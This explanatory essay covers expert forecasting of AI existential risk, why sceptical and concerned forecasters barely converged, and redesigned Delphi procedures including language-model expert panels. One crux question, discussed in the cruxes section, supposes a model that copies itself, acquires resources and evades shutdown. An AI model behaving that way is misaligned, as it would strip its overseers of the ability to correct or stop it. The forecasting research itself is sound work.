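The organisers of the 2026 AI-risk Delphi study suggested adversarial collaboration, which the Forecasting Research Institute had already tried in April and May 2023 with people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It had 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all either AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well.

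The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative.

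The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The table below shows how far each group's median moved towards the other group's first median, as a share of the original distance between the two. This is the weight of advice, applied to groups. The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), because a move from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point but means the forecaster thinks the event is ten times as likely.

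| Project | Group | First median | Last median | Share of the distance, in percentage points | Share of the distance, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Tournament | AI experts | 6% | 3% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Adversarial collaboration | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial collaboration | Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

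In log-odds, the experts in the tournament shifted their forecasts about as far as people typically do in advice experiments. The other three groups hardly shifted theirs, or shifted them in the wrong direction.

Even the concerned group's small move probably owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI risk in the weeks after GPT-4's release. Their forecasts fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, which accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean from 28.4% to 23.8%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

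The sceptics didn't move in any consistent direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose slightly.

### Why no single question could close the gap

If the two camps disagreed about AI risk because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, events would eventually show who was right. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer forecasts, most with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be about AI if it happened.

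One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues compared members of opposite camps in pairs to measure how much the answer would narrow their disagreement. The median pair's forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the researchers calculated that the answer would reduce this gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

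The figure sounds very low, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a low one. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both think there is a 20% chance that METR will find these abilities. If it does, the concerned forecaster will go up to 45% and the sceptic to 3%. If it doesn't, they will go down to 20% and 0.5%. The gap will then be either 42 points or 19.5, and its expected size is

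0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5 = 24 points,

which is exactly what it is now.

The same is true for any numbers, as long as the two people agree on how likely the event is and the concerned forecaster stays more worried whatever happens. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they also disagree about its answer. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts often gave similar answers to the short-term questions, as Morris notes, so those questions could do little to settle the long-term dispute.

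The METR question did better because the camps disagreed about it. Karger says the sceptics put the probability of the finding at about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding, so most of the expected narrowing would probably come from them.

Several events together could have a larger effect than any one of them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project couldn't measure this, because asking about every combination of 30 questions would take far too many forecasts. People may also misjudge how they will react. A sceptic who expects that seeing an AI model evade shutdown would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% might raise it to 10% when it happens.

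### Public positions and distrust

Public commitment does not seem to have been the main obstacle to convergence. An expert who has argued in print that AI is dangerous may find it embarrassing to back down, but in the tournament the experts moved much more than the superforecasters, who mostly had less of a public position on AI to defend. The concerned group also moved at least as far as the sceptics, however one measures it. Commitment may still have played some part, especially in the smaller project, where the organisers had recruited each participant to represent one side.

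People sometimes abandon their first estimate of extinction risk. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about AI, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. Their first answers clearly hadn't anchored them, though the list may have. Superforecasters and experts might react less strongly, because they know more about probabilities or have thought about the subject before.

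Distrust of the other side fits the data better. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants were therefore willing to treat other people's opinions as evidence, at least when they trusted those people's judgement. But they barely responded to the other camp's opinions, which they also knew.

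Some sceptics were frank about how little they knew. One, forecasting the price of computing power, wrote that the question was completely outside their expertise and invited corrections. Yet the sceptics as a group didn't defer to the AI specialists on extinction. They may have thought that knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. Researchers could test this more directly by asking participants how accurate they expect the other camp to be, then checking whether those who expect greater accuracy revise their forecasts more.

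Misunderstanding seems a weaker explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out that group's first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because someone who thinks this way starts from a high estimate of the risk and looks for reasons to lower it.

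In the tournament, the five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the top fifth, gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This seems to suggest that people who understood others' views were less worried, but the group was very small. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. Experts who already thought like superforecasters would have had the same advantage.

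### Different starting assumptions

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within decades unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

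These differences amount to different priors, and the agreement theorems don't apply without a common prior. Two people can then hear and understand the same arguments and still disagree.

The forecasts support this account. Both camps thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But when the organisers asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

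The camps also came much closer together on a longer-term question. They estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This question covers a longer period and more kinds of harm, so it isn't obvious which brought the camps closer. A third question, about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, provides a little evidence. The sceptics said 1% and the concerned group 32%. Including disasters that some people survive reduced the ratio between the camps' estimates but left them far apart, which suggests that the longer period made most of the difference.

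Differing views on whether advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement about extinction risk. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption. The larger disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives. The institute lists the long delay that sceptics expect between powerful AI and AI dominance as a puzzle for further research.

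The superforecasters and experts also agreed almost exactly about natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids, giving them a probability of about 0.004% by 2100. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk from a long record of impacts, but there is no such record for AI, so people have to rely on more general beliefs. That may be why tournament participants who worried more about one threat tended to worry more about the others too.

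The preference for theoretical arguments may be a result of the disagreement rather than a cause. As another reader of the institute's summary pointed out, anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same people also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects.

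Forecasters with different assumptions sometimes had similar priorities. Hadshar compared how participants in the tournament would divide extra money and researchers between threats, and found that both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. One sceptic in the later project wrote that even a 1% risk is high. A panel that can't agree on a probability may still give useful advice about what to do.

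### Selected for disagreeing

The smaller project's gap was huge partly because of whom the organisers recruited. They chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. This made sense for studying disagreement, but it makes the result a poor guide to how a typical panel would respond to debate.

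The choice of sceptics matters most. They had all taken part in the tournament, which included months of discussion and prizes for persuasion, and their forecasts had been below 1%. The organisers were therefore testing whether more debate would persuade people who had already debated at length and remained unconvinced. Superforecasters who had become more worried because of the tournament were less likely to be invited.

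People selected for their extreme forecasts would also probably converge somewhat without any debate, because extreme answers tend to move towards the average when people forecast again. Neither project had a control group that repeated its forecasts without debating, so even the small changes in the table may overstate the effect of arguing.

Selection can't explain the tournament's results in the same way, because its organisers didn't recruit people according to their forecasts, though the participants were still volunteers. Karger acknowledges that many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, and that they were younger than most people would expect.

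### How the short-term questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

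| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they aren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes all four more likely. If together they were only as informative as one result, the ratio would be between 2 and 4. The experts did better on AI, but we can't tell from four related questions how much better they are at forecasting it.

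The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were right only about AI.

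More convergence wouldn't always have improved accuracy. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' views on everything, they would have become more accurate about AI but less accurate about these climate technologies. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. However, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. The tournament therefore produced useful combined forecasts even though the two groups barely converged.

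The Forecasting Research Institute also found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and concern about extinction. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI benchmarks therefore don't show that their 0.38% was too low. Participants in the smaller project had mostly said that progress on AI capabilities wouldn't change their minds much about the long-term risk, so the unexpected benchmark results alone may not bring the camps closer to agreement.

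The success of the no-change rule suggests that assuming slow change is a good habit on many questions, but it probably misled the superforecasters about AI. But when progress is very fast, anyone inclined to predict fast progress will score well, whether or not they understand the causes. The four AI results also concern what AI can do, not whether it will harm anyone.

The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute can then also check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years are more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

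### Asking the same people again

Because so many experts had dropped out, Karger's institute decided to survey 100 experts for a later study of nuclear risk, and perhaps survey them again, instead of asking them to debate for four months. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel takes a similar approach, repeatedly asking a group of experts for forecasts as AI develops.

A panel that answers over several years can respond to events as they happen, whereas people in a debate have only arguments about events that haven't happened yet. This suits people like the sceptics, who said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. A long-running panel also gives researchers a growing record of each expert's accuracy, which the tournament's participants didn't have while they were arguing about AI.

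Surveys of AI researchers suggest that events can change forecasts considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. The median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

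Those changes may not all come from researchers changing their minds. If different researchers answer each survey, the median can move because the sample has changed. Sarma and colleagues also note that asking about the same milestone in a different way can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is about as large as the 13-year change. A panel in which the same people answer the same questions avoids both problems, as long as few of them drop out.

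Events that change everyone's forecasts don't necessarily bring those forecasts closer together. If all the experts move their dates ten years earlier, they disagree as much as before. An event can also increase disagreement, as in the example where the gap between a sceptic and a concerned forecaster widened from 24 points to 42. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

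Repeated surveys can't show how arguments affect forecasts, because the experts only answer questions. The two debates couldn't separate the effect of arguments from the effect of news. An organiser could study both effects by randomly assigning half of a long-running panel to debate its forecasts between surveys, while the other half only answered the surveys again. Both halves would see the same news, so if the half that debated converged more, the arguments would be the likely reason.

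## Redesigned procedures and how they performed

Most organisers can't keep a panel together for years, but they can change what happens between two rounds or how they use the answers afterwards. Some proposals are meant to make experts more willing to revise their first answer, and others to stop them from following the majority. A few are designed for panels in which most experts won't change their answers.

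### Richer reasons, assessed one by one

Bolger and Wright argue that a Delphi round improves the panel's answer only when panellists far from the truth move further than those close to it. Panellists therefore need some clue about where the truth lies, as well as more willingness to move. The majority's position is a bad clue when a minority is right.

Their 2011 proposals deal with these problems separately. One is to increase panellists' involvement and motivation so that they give other people's views more weight. Another, meant to provide the clue, is to collect detailed reasoning with each answer and have panellists evaluate all of it, including the reasons behind unpopular opinions. In the vaccine example, an organiser might list the reasons for and against approval in random order, leave out how many experts gave each one, and have everyone rate each reason's relevance before giving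 a second estimate. The four experts who hadn't heard about the promised fast review would then have to consider that reason.

The evidence for this is indirect. Laboratory experiments on written reasons had mixed results and did not establish whether panellists would recognise the best reason if they had to assess every one.

Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, still consider giving panellists each other's reasons the key to better revisions, but they note that experts often can't explain how they reach a judgement, perhaps because it rests on many past cases. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients may be right without being able to say why, and a procedure that rewards good explanations would then favour a more articulate colleague.

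The workload could also be a problem. If 20 panellists each give one reason for each of 10 items, each panellist has 190 reasons from the others to assess. At half a minute per reason, that takes 95 minutes, and the people who give up may be the ones who disagree.

### Arguing against one's own answer

Organisers can also ask panellists to look for reasons their own answer might be wrong. This targets anchoring without revealing the majority's view, so it adds no pressure to conform.

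The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which people guessed twice. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* (reposted by The Living Library) reports that the average of a person's two guesses was usually closer to the truth than the first guess alone. The main drawback, according to the article, is that people anchor on their first guess, so the second is usually similar.

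If both guesses are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them cuts expected squared error by a fraction (1 − r) ÷ 2 compared with either guess alone. The cut is only 5% at a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for one person guessing twice, and 25% at 0.5, which is more like two colleagues. A prompt to argue against oneself is therefore useful if it makes the errors less correlated without making the second guess much less accurate.

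In a Delphi study, the second answer normally replaces the first, so organisers don't get this benefit. They could average each expert's two answers, but that would be a mistake if the expert had learned something important in between.

A panel can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the research on this method as mixed. Perhaps people find it easy to discount an argument when they know the speaker was told to make it.

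### Discussion with and without a first estimate

The most drastic remedy for anchoring on a first answer is to skip the step of asking for one. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* reports that pairs of people were much less accurate on every type of task when they discussed questions without first making separate estimates, because they considered a narrower range of answers.

When both partners had made their own estimates first, discussion helped on questions where the answer could be almost any number, because partners caught each other's enormous errors. On questions with a limited range of answers, discussion did about as well as averaging the two estimates. Most Delphi questions have a limited range, because panellists answer with a probability or a rating from 1 to 9.

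Minson and Mueller had found a similar drawback in an earlier experiment. Pairs who talked before making individual estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked separately gave an error of 34.4 points. Dropping the first estimate removes an anchor, but also the only answers people give before others influence them.

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) kept the first estimate and tested what discussion adds. Students answered 16 questions, such as the top speed of the world's fastest train, and then answered them again. About a third worked alone both times. The others exchanged messages in groups of 8 to 10 for 90 seconds before each second answer, with a table of everyone's first estimates and confidence on the screen.

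Students who worked alone didn't improve on any question. In the discussion groups, individual errors fell detectably on 12 of the 16 questions, and the typical error on the train question fell from 86 to 64 miles per hour. The member with the worst first estimate changed more than the others on every question, and the member with the best changed less on most, which is the pattern Bolger and Wright want to see.

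The main tests compared individuals' errors, however, and convergence alone can reduce those. Some of the gain may also have come from the table of numbers and not from the messages. The researchers themselves could predict improved second answers with a model that ignores everything the students wrote:

second estimate = (c ÷ n) × own first estimate + (1 − c ÷ n) × group median,

where n is the size of the group and c is the number of members the student expects to beat. Someone in a group of 10 who expects to beat three others would give the median a weight of 0.7. When the researchers classified the messages, their content explained only about 3% of the variation in the groups' accuracy.

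Half of the discussion groups earned bonuses for each member's accuracy, and the other half for the accuracy of the group's median, but the type of bonus made no consistent difference. If motivation is part of the remedy, as Bolger and Wright suggest, improving it will probably take more than switching between individual and group bonuses.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, which the cybersecurity experts in the AI-risk studies followed, uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence, not to reach agreement. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) applied it to 14 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. The exercise required only a teleconference, email and electronic forms.

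1. Recruit widely. The researchers invited 305 people with varied backgrounds, and 76 took part in the first round.
2. Investigate. Participants had two weeks to look into the questions alone. For each question they gave a best estimate, a lower and an upper limit, and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits.
3. Show the results. The researchers divided the participants into eight groups and sent each group an anonymous graph of its members' estimates, together with their comments.
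4. Discuss. For ten days, participants sent comments to a facilitator, who circulated them daily and asked people with extreme estimates to explain their reasoning.
5. Estimate. The 58 people who remained entered their second estimates privately on a blank form.
6. Aggregate. The researchers averaged each group's best estimates, lower limits and upper limits.

To make the ranges comparable, the researchers converted them all to 80% confidence. If someone gave a best estimate of 20 and was 60% confident that the truth lay between 10 and 30, the researchers multiplied the distance from 20 to each end of the range by 80/60, which gave a new range of about 7 to 33. Participants could change the new range if it didn't match what they believed.

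The researchers could score 13 of the 14 questions. They rescaled each one so that the lowest answer anyone gave was 0 and the highest was 1. If x is the rescaled truth and b the rescaled best estimate, the error score is the average over all questions of

| log₁₀((x + 1) ÷ (b + 1)) |.

A score of 0 is perfect. When the truth is at the bottom of the range of answers, a score of 0.042 means the answer was off by about 10% of that range.

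| Estimate | Median error score | Share of 80% ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, first round | 0.042 | 69% |
| Group averages, first round | 0.031 | 69% |
| Group averages, second round | 0.027 | 77% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from averaging the first answers, which requires no second round. The second round more clearly improved calibration, or how often the ranges contained the truth. This rose from 69% to 77%, a difference of one question out of 13.

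Hemming and colleagues found little sign of groupthink, but participants seemed to anchor strongly on their first estimates. The typical participant changed their best estimate on only 3 of the 13 questions, but changed the range around it on 7. Discussion evidently changed how sure people were more often than what they thought most likely, and a Delphi form with space for only a single rating would not record this.

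When people did change a best estimate, they got closer to the truth about two thirds of the time. The group averages got closer only 52% of the time, although six of the eight groups improved overall.

Some of the biggest gains came from correcting mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow after confusing the question with one about coral cover, then corrected the figure to 0.6, much closer to the true number of 0.14. In a group of eight, that correction alone would lower the average estimate by more than 7. Such corrections don't depend on how much weight people give to a colleague's opinion, so a panel can benefit from discussion even if nobody is willing to defer to anyone else.

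Hemming and colleagues had no control group that simply answered twice, and they accept that participants might have improved just by looking again. Students who worked alone in Gürçay's experiment gained nothing from a second attempt, which makes this less likely. But the students couldn't look anything up, whereas the reef forecasters had weeks to do so.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the IDEA protocol on forecasts of geopolitical events. It performed well compared with a plain average of forecasts and with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it also helped people predict which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Much of this evidence comes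 from the researchers who developed IDEA, so independent tests would be valuable.

Discussion may weaken the protection that anonymity gives. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends removing names from the graphs so that seniority and reputation don't affect how people judge an estimate. In a live workshop, though, panellists can often guess who gave an estimate from who defends it. Hemming's email version avoids this but takes weeks.

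Organisers also use IDEA for ratings. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored emerging issues privately, discussed them and then scored them again. The organisers chose not to seek consensus, which reduces the pressure to conform.

### Tournament teams and honest scoring

Forecasting tournaments let people argue for longer. Gürçay and colleagues cite a geopolitical tournament in which teams forecast more accurately than people working alone. Teammates shared information and reasons, motivated each other and corrected obvious errors. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, who reported those results in 2014, also found that training in probability and grouping the best forecasters in elite teams improved accuracy.

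Teams in the later tournament on existential risks had the same opportunities but barely converged. Geopolitical questions usually have answers within months, so teammates can often settle a disagreement by finding a relevant fact, and they learn whose judgement to trust, but neither helps much with a forecast for 2100.

Tournaments also score their participants. Hemming and colleagues define a proper scoring rule as one that gives people their best score for reporting what they really believe. A common example for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected penalty is

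p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by setting q equal to p. Reporting the group's median of 40% while believing 60% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, and so does keeping an earlier answer of 80% after coming to believe 60%. The rule therefore discourages both conforming to the group and sticking to an earlier answer, but it can't correct for an expert who sincerely gives the group's view too little weight.

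Hemming and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether IDEA's own scores are proper in this sense. No such score is possible for ratings of importance.

### Weighting by past performance

These changes all depend on panellists revising their answers. Organisers can instead change how much each answer counts. In performance weighting, experts also answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and those who do well get more weight on the study's main questions. Experts who won't revise their answers therefore have more or less influence depending on how accurate they are.

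Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which weighting experts by their performance improved group judgements. Their own results suggest that organisers should measure accuracy instead of relying on reputation. Participants' years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict their accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate forecasters.

Good calibration questions are hard to find. In *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of a parasite that kills oysters, the organisers wrote 15 questions with the help of two international experts, who then couldn't join the panel because they knew the answers.

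Even with 15 questions, an expert's score depends a lot on luck. Suppose one expert's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and another's only 60% of the time. Over 13 independent questions, the number Hemming's team could score, the worse expert will do at least as well as the better one about 18% of the time. An organiser who relies heavily on so few answers to weight experts will therefore sometimes give the worse one more influence.

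In the vaccine panel, for example, the unweighted mean of the first answers is 35%. If the expert who said 80% gets half of the total weight and the other four share the rest equally, the forecast rises to about 52%, which is a large change to base on a short record.

The calibration questions also have to resemble the real ones. Bolger and Wright (2016) report Wilson's suggestion that short-term forecasts could serve as calibration questions for longer-term ones. The existential-risk tournament gives some reason to doubt this, since accuracy on its short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's ratings of extinction risk. Performance weights might have changed the tournament's combined forecast, but it isn't clear that they would have improved it.

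### Adjusting for shared information

Organisers can also give less weight to experts who rely on the same source. Suppose the four vaccine experts who answered 10, 20, 25 and 40% all used one dataset, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while the expert who said 80% worked independently. If all five are equally accurate, the four together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts. The best weights are then 0.54 for the mean of the four and 0.46 for the fifth expert, which give a forecast of almost 50%, compared with 35% when all five count equally. This reduces the expected squared error by about a fifth.

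But if all five experts are in fact independent, the same weights raise expected squared error by 42% compared with a plain average. Organisers rarely know the correlation, so a rougher method may be safer. They could ask every expert to list their main sources, then report both the plain average and an average that counts each group of experts with the same sources as one expert. The second figure would be 52% here, and readers could see how much the result depends on whether the experts are assumed to be independent.

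The reef forecasts suggest that shared errors limit the benefit of averaging more estimates. When Hemming and colleagues averaged all 58 second-round estimates, the error score was 0.029, no better than the 0.027 of a typical group with five to nine members. If the errors had been independent, averaging the larger group would have cancelled out much more of the error.

### Keeping the first answers and deciding when to stop

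Later adjustments are easier if organisers keep the answers from the first round and publish them beside the final ones. The first-round answers show more accurately how much the experts disagreed before they influenced each other.

The record also contains panellists' misreadings. The estimate of 60 starfish should stay there, but nobody should treat it as evidence of real disagreement about the reef. Organisers could ask panellists why they revised an estimate, and mark corrections of misreadings separately from changes of opinion.

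Researchers also have to decide whether to count the first answers of people who leave. In the reef study, 18 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. Using their first answers as final ones made the groups slightly less accurate, by 0.002 on the error score, and slightly worse calibrated. Those who left had been as accurate as the others in the first round but missed the chance to improve. The result might be different in a panel where frustrated dissenters leave.

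Organisers also have to decide when to stop. If they continue until the panel agrees, a minority can end the study only by giving in. Stopping once responses hardly change, as Bolger and colleagues describe, allows the panel to finish while still divided.

Stability can refer to individuals or to the group. If 10 out of 100 panellists move from a rating of 3 to 8 while 10 others move from 8 to 3, the distribution stays the same, although a fifth of the panel changed their ratings. An organiser who wants to know whether panellists are still learning from each other should look at individual changes. A stable distribution may be enough for a reader who needs only the final result.

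A panel that ignores the feedback is also stable, so the stability rule makes more sense when combined with Bolger and Wright's structured evaluation. If panellists have had to assess every reason and still don't change their ratings, further rounds with the same material are unlikely to achieve much.

### Panels of language models

Replacing the experts with language models is a more radical redesign. It mainly targets cost and delay, since a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz automated everything except choosing the question and the evidence:

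1. They give a model one of five roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, together with the evidence. It produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. They repeat this for the other four roles.
2. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
3. Each simulated panellist receives the summary and either revises or confirms its estimate.
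4. The researchers take the mean or median of the final estimates.

Repeating the human experts' ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes for each model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

The researchers first checked accuracy on questions with known answers. They withheld an AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and had the simulated panel estimate it from other agents' results and descriptions of the agent. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But these tests used only one round, so they can't show whether feedback between rounds makes such a panel more accurate.

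The ransomware study did have a second round, but it had no true answers to check the estimates against. The table shows the researchers' measure of how far the panellists' estimates differed.

| Panel | Spread in round 1 | Spread in round 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

The Claude panel converged much more than the humans did, while the GPT panel started with little disagreement. The simulated experts cited the panel's average or the feedback in about half of their written reasons. Conformity is therefore a bigger concern than anchoring for organisers of such panels.

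### Roles and base models

Human panels get their variety from their members' training and experience, while simulated panels can vary the role or the underlying language model. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which fell to 0.5 after feedback. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points, which fell to 4.4 after feedback.

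Base models clearly produce more variety, but the small drop from 4.8 to 4.4 doesn't mean that the panellists' arguments had little effect. Each panel ran on a single model and received feedback only on its own members' estimates. A mixed panel might have converged just as quickly.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware workshop with five copies of the same superforecaster role in place of the five specialists. The panel's estimates changed by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude, whereas the two human groups in that workshop had differed by 16.6 points. A role seems to change how a model explains its estimates more than the estimates themselves.

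Different answers also don't guarantee independent errors. Most specialists in both panels made the same mistake on the ambiguous ransom question, so an organiser who had treated the two base models as independent sources of evidence would have been misled.

As with the starfish, the panel needed a clearer question more than another round. Feedback had not corrected the mistake, but when Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question concerned only victims who pay, all ten simulated panellists started within 6% of the right figure.

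On other questions the base models disagreed widely. For the number of criminal groups using the most capable AI, the final median was 27 with GPT-5.1, 175 with Claude and 30 among the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between base models and the spread in the first round as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. That is sensible, as long as nobody takes agreement between models as proof that they are right.

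Organisers can restart a simulated panel with no record of its earlier answers, which is its one advantage in dealing with anchoring. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then ran it again with observations made after 2018. The median estimates from GPT-5.1 fell by 11 to 28%. Human experts who updated their own forecasts would have had their old numbers in mind. Restarting also makes it easy to run the second round both with and without the mediator's summary, which provides the repeat-only control that most human studies lack.

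Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose using such panels for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. They value the method because other people can reproduce the estimates and inspect the reasoning. Small errors in those estimates can greatly change the overall result. In one argument fragment, seven parts all had to hold, and each needed a probability of 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. At 97% each, the whole would reach only 81%. If a panel reproducibly converged on 99% when the right figure was 97%, it would give false reassurance every time.

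### Combining experts with a model

Hybrid designs add an AI model to a panel of human experts as an extra source. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of six senior experts and a human facilitator. The small panels are meant to reduce the burden on experts and the number who drop out, while the model covers the published evidence.

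In a comparison on chronic insomnia, Gemini's ratings fell on the same side as the panel's majority on 19 of 20 items. The exception was a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed because they work in the short term. The experts were more cautious, citing the lack of long-term data and limits on prescribing. They also gave reasons based on practical experience, feasibility and how treatment should change over time. Gemini's answers included none of these, and a summary of the literature would have missed them.

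The researchers also tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels from evidence available beforehand. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 items in the results section, but 84% agreement on 32 items in the discussion. Both figures may be too high because Gemini could have learned the published conclusions during training, even though the instructions restricted it to earlier sources. Lorenz and Fritz tested their models for this kind of memorisation and found that recall alone was much less accurate than the panel's estimates.

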